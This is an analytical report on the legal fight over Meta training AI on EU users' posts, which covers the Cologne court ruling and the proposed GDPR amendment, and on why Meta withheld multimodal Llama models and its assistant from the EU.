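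Meta said it had sent more than two billion notifications since 22 May 2024, but that figure doesn't show how many people found and completed the form. Meta improved the form before trying again, and by May 2025 it worked inside the apps and reasons were optional. heise online's *Data protection officer finds Meta's AI training with user data "unbelievable"* reported that Andreas Mundt, the head of Germany's cartel office, was still not satisfied and thought users needed an easy-to-find button that required no instructions.

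noyb's last objection was that nobody can take the data back. Meta's own form stated that an objection would apply only to the future. In 2025 noyb added that Meta could hardly recall or update a model such as Llama after publishing it. Meta told the Cologne court that it would leave the data of people who objected out of later training runs, so that the information would, as the judges put it, fade. This answers the complaint for Meta's future models only, not for weights that people have already downloaded. HmbBfDI was blunt about this: with current technology, the influence of training data cannot be removed from a model.

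### The pause and the restart

Meta had told the DPC about its plans in March 2024. The Irish authority at first wanted to approve them, heise online reported. On 14 June, eight days after noyb's complaints, Meta announced that it would stop at the DPC's request and said it was disappointed. The DPC did not explain at the time why it had changed its mind. The complaints and the public protest probably contributed, though the DPC (2025) later wrote only that it had reviewed Meta's first documents and identified "a number of issues".

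After the Board's opinion, Meta submitted a revised plan. On 14 April 2025 it announced that training would begin on 27 May, giving users about six weeks to object. The plan covered public posts, comments, photos and videos, including old ones, as well as what people typed to Meta AI, which had just become available in the EU. Users could object to the use of their posts but not to the use of their conversations with the assistant.

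The consumer advice centre and noyb reacted within weeks. noyb sent Meta a cease-and-desist letter on 14 May, according to the Norwegian consumer council, which also protested to Meta (Forbrukerrådet, 2025). noyb threatened an EU-wide injunction and a possible class action. It calculated that damages of €500 for each of 400 million users would come to €200 billion, a total that would apply only if every user were entitled to damages.

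heise online's *Meta's use of EU data for AI may lead to lawsuit* warned that an objection made after 26 May would apply only to posts published later. This seems too pessimistic. By the Hamburg authority's account, a late objection cannot undo training that has already taken place, but it does count for all future training.

The DPC published its position on 21 May. It listed what Meta had changed: clearer notices, the easier form, measures to remove identifying details from the data, and filters on the model's output. It required Meta to report by October 2025 on whether the safeguards worked. The DPC did not declare the training lawful, but chose to monitor it rather than forbid it, so Meta could proceed. But Hamburg's authority, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), opened urgent proceedings seeking a ban of at least three months for people in Germany. Meta still began training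 on 27 May.

### The Cologne decision

On 12 May, Verbraucherzentrale NRW applied to the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an injunction. The court heard both sides on 22 May and rejected the application the next day. It had to decide quickly, on a summary examination, and could not refer questions to the European Court of Justice. Meta had to prove necessity, but only by showing that its account was more likely true than not.

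The judges applied the same three steps as the Board. They accepted Meta's interest in a regional assistant. On necessity, the consumer centre argued that Meta could use anonymised or synthetic data, or train only on conversations with the assistant, and that it had to justify every item of data. The court saw no sufficiently reliable alternative and declined to require item-by-item justification because nobody could provide it.

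The court examined the balancing of interests more closely. It found that users had to expect AI training only on what they posted from 26 June 2024, the starting date in Meta's first announcement. Meta then called the training off, but the court held that this made no difference because the company's general intention was already clear. On this view, anyone who read in Weiß's July 2024 article that no EU data would be used for now already had to expect the training. Hamburg's data protection commissioner, Thomas Fuchs, whom the court also heard, would have set the date at 27 May 2025.

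For older posts the court therefore found no such expectation, but it still decided for Meta because users could object or make their posts private. This reasoning does not work for Karin Vogt, and the judges conceded that people in her position cannot prevent the use of their data. The same applies to people in posts by schools and kindergartens, which could not object for their accounts. The court nevertheless considered the intrusion slight because the posts were already public, Meta removed some identifying details, and a model is unlikely to reproduce something that appears only once in its training data. The last point is reasonable for a single remark about a hip operation, but less reassuring for someone mentioned in hundreds of posts.

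The weakest part of the judgment concerns sensitive data. The court was certain that Meta's dataset would contain some, and it accepted that the exception for information people have obviously made public themselves covers what the man in Bonn wrote about his own health but not what he wrote about Vogt's. Under the case law of the Court of Justice, one sensitive item can be enough to make processing a whole dataset unlawful if the sensitive data has not been separated out. The Cologne judges avoided this result by applying the reasoning of a ruling on search engines, in which the ban on processing sensitive data takes effect only after the person concerned has asked for removal. But unlike a search engine, which can drop a link on request, a trained model keeps what it has learned, and Vogt cannot ask for the removal of a post she has never seen.

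The court cited the AI Act to support its reading. It argued that Europe could hardly lead in AI if Article 9 of the GDPR made large-scale training impossible, and that the legislature would have said so if it had wanted to prevent such training. Earlier in the judgment, however, the court had held that the AI Act does not affect the GDPR. The court expressly left open whether a full trial would require a reference to the Court of Justice.

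The consumer centre had also invoked the Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest platforms combine personal data from different services. The judges held that putting Facebook and Instagram posts into one training set was not "combining" them, because Meta did not link each person's data across the two services.

### Courts and lawmakers since the start

heise online's *Urgent decision* reported that the Cologne judgment is final only for the urgent proceedings and that the parties could still go to a full trial. Another organisation also tried to stop the training in a German court and failed. In *AI hot mess*, the law professor Pesch criticised shortcomings in both judgments and the lack of public details about the Cologne procedure. Neither defeat settled the legal basis for the training, which Rudl still called shaky in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* in October 2026.

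EU lawmakers may settle the question instead. The European Commission has proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, and the member states agreed their position on its data protection part on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). A new Article 88bis would state that companies may process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest. Companies already rely on this basis, as KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) pointed out, so the article would mainly write a disputed practice into law. The member states decided to keep the GDPR's existing definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

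noyb's *AI* (2026) called the decision "digital expropriation". It reads the article as a general licence under which AI companies' interests would automatically prevail, even over people who have never been their customers. KIberblick's paraphrase is milder. If the article refers companies to the existing provision on legitimate interest, the balancing test in that provision could survive, and much will depend on the final wording. The right to object would remain in any case, though noyb replies that it would have applied without the new article too. For people like Vogt it would be as hard to use as it is now.

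noyb also wrote that Germany had supported the text. Rudl reported that Germany voted against it, together with Austria and Estonia, and cited government sources who said that Berlin had wanted an impact assessment first. His account is the more specific of the two.

None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to adopt its own position in February 2027 and must then negotiate with the member states and the Commission. Its political camps were still far apart in early October, according to Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026).

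## Why Meta's models and assistant came late to the EU

While Meta argued with regulators over Europeans' posts, it also kept some of its AI out of the EU. In July 2024 Weiß reported in heise online that the next multimodal Llama model would not launch there. Meta's assistant, Meta AI, was also unavailable in the EU until March 2025, when it reached Meta's apps there with only some of its American functions. Companies and private developers based in the EU still have no licence for the multimodal Llama models.

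"Not available in the EU" can mean any of three things:

- A company does not offer a product. Until March 2025, a WhatsApp user in Munich had no Meta AI button to press.
- A company does not grant a licence. A developer in Munich may have a copy of a model's weights but no right to use them.
- A website blocks a download. A developer in Munich cannot fetch the weights from that site, whatever the licence allows.

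Meta did not offer the assistant. For the multimodal models, it refused EU developers a licence and also had downloads blocked.

### Which law was the obstacle?

Axios' *Scoop* (2024) broke the story and quoted Meta's explanation, "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". A Meta spokesperson gave heise online almost the same sentence, which names no law. Weiß wrote that it was not entirely clear whether the uncertainty came from the AI Act, the Digital Markets Act (DMA) or the GDPR, and considered each.

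The AI Act was the newest, published only days earlier. Weiß mentioned critics who found it too vague, but pointed out that it "by no means prohibits chatbots or multimodal models". She was right, and the Act's rules for general-purpose models give a further reason to doubt this explanation. They do not treat a model more strictly because it can process images, but they do become stricter with the amount of computation used in training. By that measure, the text-only Llama 3.1 405B was the model most exposed to the stricter rules, yet Meta released it in the EU while withholding multimodal models with 11 and 90 billion parameters.

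Weiß's date for the Act's high-risk rules was at least a year too early. She wrote that the bans on especially risky uses would apply from February 2025, and the rules for general-purpose models and high-risk applications six months later. She was right about the bans and the general-purpose models. But under Article 113 of the Act as adopted, most of the high-risk rules were to apply from August 2026, and those for AI built into already regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these two dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The error does not affect her argument, because a language model offered for download is not in itself a high-risk application.

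Weiß compared Meta with Apple, which was holding back its Apple Intelligence functions in the EU and had specifically cited the DMA as the reason. She found it unclear why AI services would violate that law. Apple brought the functions to European iPhones the following spring.

The last possible reason Weiß gave was the GDPR, because of the dispute over training on users' posts. Axios was more definite, reporting that Meta's problem was the GDPR and not the AI Act. Meta said it had briefed European regulators in advance, received only minimal feedback and addressed it. The regulators sent dozens of questions a couple of weeks after the pause.

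Axios also reported that Meta would launch the new model in the United Kingdom, whose data protection law is nearly identical to the GDPR. The wording of the law was therefore not the obstacle, but the UK launch supports Meta's narrower complaint that European regulators took much longer than others to interpret the same rules.

Meta argued that it needed European data to reflect local language and culture. That doesn't explain why it held back multimodal models but not text models, which need such data at least as much. Photographs raise harder privacy questions because they show faces, but neither Axios nor Weiß reported that Meta made this argument.

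### Llama 3.1 was available in the EU

A few days later, Weiß wrote in a heise online report on the release of Llama 3.1 that, "as previously stated", it would not initially be released in the EU. This was a mistake. Axios had reported that Meta would make its larger, text-only Llama 3 model available to customers and companies there. The Decoder's *Meta's future open-source AI models won't launch in the EU for now* said the same before the release, and *Meta Withholds Models From Europe* said it of the whole Llama 3.1 family. Meta's own *Troubleshooting & FAQ* lists 3.2, 3.3 and 4 as the Llama versions with an EU restriction.

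The error probably goes back to her first article, which left open whether the withheld multimodal model was the 400-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 expected that week. They were different models, but when the large one appeared, she applied the announced exclusion to it. Her own report mentioned that Llama 3.1 now supported German, which hinted that something was wrong.

A German company that believed this mistaken claim would have ruled out a model it was free to download, adapt and run on its own machines.

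### The EU clause in the licence

The exclusion that Meta had announced took effect on 25 September 2024 with Llama 3.2. It is easy to miss because the licence grants "worldwide" rights in its first section, while the exclusion is in a separate usage policy that the licence incorporates a few paragraphs later. *Multi-modal Llama EU availability*, a blog post by Durner from the time of the release, quotes the passage. For multimodal models, the rights "are not being granted to you" if you are "an individual domiciled in" the EU or "a company with a principal place of business in" it. The restriction "does not apply to end users of a product or service" that contains such a model.

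Durner also found a notice on Hugging Face, the website where most developers get open models, stating that Meta had disallowed access in the EU and that downloads would not work from there. The two small text-only models in the same release, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, were available as usual.

The block and the clause do not affect exactly the same people. If the block depends on where a computer is, as the notice suggests, a Munich start-up could get around it by renting a server in Zurich but would still have no licence. The block could also stop an American engineer visiting Munich from downloading the file, even with a valid licence.

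Meta's FAQ shows how the clause works in particular cases. The table applies the FAQ's answers to Munich and to an imaginary company headquartered in Boston.

| Who wants to use a multimodal Llama model? | Does Meta allow it? |
|---|---|
| A company based in Munich | No |
| A Munich resident, for a private project | No |
| The same resident, working directly for the Boston company | Yes, for that work |
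| Developers in the Boston company's Munich office | Yes |
| A separate Munich company belonging to the same group | No |
| A Munich customer using the Boston company's app | Yes |

A Boston company can build an app on a multimodal Llama model and sell it in Munich, but a Munich competitor cannot build the same app. Axios had expected a broader exclusion that might also prevent foreign companies from selling products with these models in Europe. Weiß had written that an EU restriction would leave people unable to use the model even though Meta published it as open source. That was right about European developers, but their customers can still use products that foreign companies build on it.

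This makes it hard to see the clause as protecting Europeans' data, since the Boston app may process just as much of it. The clause's geography also does not match the GDPR, which applies in Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein as well as the EU. The clause excludes only the EU, so a developer in Oslo may use the models. The AI Act is a better fit, because it did not yet apply in Norway when Meta wrote the clause. However, Meta may simply have drafted the clause loosely.

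Meta kept the clause in later versions, with varying effect:

| Model | Release | Input | EU clause | What EU developers may use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | Text | No | All models |
| Llama 3.2 | September 2024 | Text; larger models also images | Yes | Text-only models |
| Llama 3.3 | December 2024 | Text | Yes | The model, since it is text-only |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | Text and images | Yes | Neither Scout nor Maverick |
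| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | Text, images and video | No | The model |

The clause had nothing to restrict in Llama 3.3. In *Is EU use permitted with THIS model?*, ptrdvn asked on Hugging Face whether the clause applied to the 70-billion-parameter model, and Meta's account replied that the model was text-only.

The Llama 4 usage policy kept the earlier wording on multimodal models, which excluded EU developers from the whole release because Scout and Maverick are both multimodal. The Decoder's *Meta releases first multimodal Llama-4 models, leaves EU out in the cold* called the limitation new, although it was by then in its third version, and reported that Meta attributed it to uncertainty about the AI Act. Nine months earlier, Axios had reported that the AI Act was not the issue. Given these conflicting reports, Weiß's decision in July 2024 not to settle on one law as the cause looks sensible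 in hindsight.

Weiß's Llama 4 article in heise online does not mention the EU exclusion, although she had reported the plan for it and the clause was in the usage policy on release day. The article describes Scout and Maverick as available and adds that people can develop the models further despite the missing code and training data. For a German developer, the exclusion was the most important omission in her Llama coverage, because neither German companies nor individuals living in Germany and working on their own projects had the right to develop the models.

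Meta dropped the EU exclusion for at least one multimodal model, Muse Glimmer. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) confirms that the model accepts images and video and is released under the Apache 2.0 licence, which grants rights worldwide with no exception for the EU. The AI Act and the GDPR were both still in force, so neither law made it impossible for Meta to license a multimodal model to Europeans.

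### The assistant arrives

On 20 March 2025 Meta announced that its assistant was coming to Europe. Weiß reported in heise online that Meta AI would appear gradually in WhatsApp, Facebook, Messenger and Instagram, behind a round blue icon. It could search the internet and collect posts and short videos on a subject, such as Canada for someone planning a holiday there. In WhatsApp, people could also call it into a group chat by typing "@Meta AI" and a question.

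Weiß reported that the German version offered only text chat, while Americans could also talk to the assistant through Meta's Ray-Ban glasses, generate images, set reminders and build their own chatbots in a tool called AI Studio. In July 2024 she had predicted that without the multimodal model the glasses would be "at most half-smart" in the EU. The Decoder's *Meta launches AI assistant in EU with limited features* confirmed this, reporting that the glasses still could not answer questions about what the wearer was looking at. Meta chose not to offer these functions; the licence clause did not require this, since Meta owns the models and the clause exempts end users.

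Weiß quoted Meta's explanation that the launch had taken longer than the company would have liked because of the complexity of Europe's regulatory systems. She ended by remarking that the specific regulatory obstacles were unknown. Meta's *Europe, Meet Your Newest Assistant* (2025), the announcement she quoted, does not identify them either. It announces a roll-out in six European languages and 41 European countries, including those in the EU. At least 14 of these countries are therefore outside the EU, and they had waited just as long. Meta seems to have treated most of the continent as one region, regardless of the law in each country.

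Meta launched its assistant in Europe without the local data it had said it needed. When it paused its training plans in June 2024, it wrote that without such data it could offer only a second-rate assistant, and that it therefore could not launch Meta AI in Europe for the time being. According to The Decoder, Meta confirmed that it had not trained the launch model on EU users' data. Meta announced only on 14 April, almost four weeks after the launch, that it would resume the training (AP, 2025).

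So Meta could run the assistant in the EU without European posts, and presumably could have done so in 2024. Its claim that the result would be worse may still be true, but in that case Meta chose to wait for a better product when no rule required it to.

Regulation may still have played a part. In December 2024, between the pause and the launch, the European Data Protection Board confirmed that companies could in principle rely on legitimate interest to develop AI models. Meta also wanted to train on people's conversations with the assistant, so it had reason to seek clarity before opening the service to hundreds of millions of people. The United Kingdom, which has a similar law, got Meta AI in October 2024, five months before the EU, according to Euronews' *Meta rolls out AI tools in EU, despite previous regulatory problems* (2025).

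In September 2024, Meta joined several dozen companies and researchers, including Ericsson and Spotify, in signing an open letter titled *Europe needs regulatory certainty on AI*. The signatories called European decisions on data fragmented and unpredictable, and asked for quick, consistent decisions that would allow training on European data. They warned that Europe could otherwise miss out on open models and multimodal models. Their complaint about uncertainty was reasonable, since even Meta's lead regulator asked the Board for guidance that month.

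The letter is less convincing as a defence of the exclusion. Uncertainty about training data is a reason to hesitate before training on Europeans' posts, but it doesn't obviously justify denying Europeans a model that Meta had already trained without them. The Decoder had suggested in July 2024 that Meta and Apple were withholding technology to press the EU for more favourable rules. The letter appeared less than a week before Llama 3.2 and its EU clause, which fits that suggestion but is only circumstantial evidence. Meta could have had a real legal worry and also used it for lobbying.

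### What EU users have in late 2026

Some of the missing functions have since arrived. Webwise, an Irish internet safety service, explains in an undated guide how to generate images with Meta AI in WhatsApp and warns that some functions are still reaching Europe gradually.

Meta's newest assistant, Muse, reached the EU three months after its US launch, compared with 18 months for Meta AI. Muse is an agent that carries out tasks such as booking a ski weekend. It started in the United States on 8 September 2026 and reached the United Kingdom in November, according to iTouch.hu's *Meta Muse AI ügynök elérhető az EU-ban* (2026). Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) announced on 7 December that it was available in the EU. Muse can read a user's email and calendar if the user connects them, and it asks for approval before sending a message or buying something. GeekRadar's *Meta’s Muse arrives in the EU with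 separate controls for access* (2026) reported that it is open to adults on iPhones, Android phones and the web, and that a separate setting controls whether Meta may use their conversations to improve its models.

Meta AI's place in WhatsApp has also become a competition case. The EU's competition commissioner recalled that people could once use rival assistants there too, including ChatGPT, Perplexity and the smaller Luzia and Poke (Ribera (2026), in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*). In October 2025 Meta announced a policy that shut them out from January 2026, leaving only Meta AI. In March it let them back in for a fee.

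In *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), the European Commission took the preliminary view that Meta was abusing a dominant position and that the fee had the same practical effect as the ban. On 9 June 2026 it ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days. The order rests on general competition law, not on the DMA that Weiß had considered in 2024.

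Meta announced an appeal. It objected that OpenAI and other very large companies would now get for free a service that many European businesses pay for (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). It had also argued that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified excluding them. The Commission rejected both arguments in its full decision, published in October, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. The order applies until the investigation ends or June 2029, whichever comes first.
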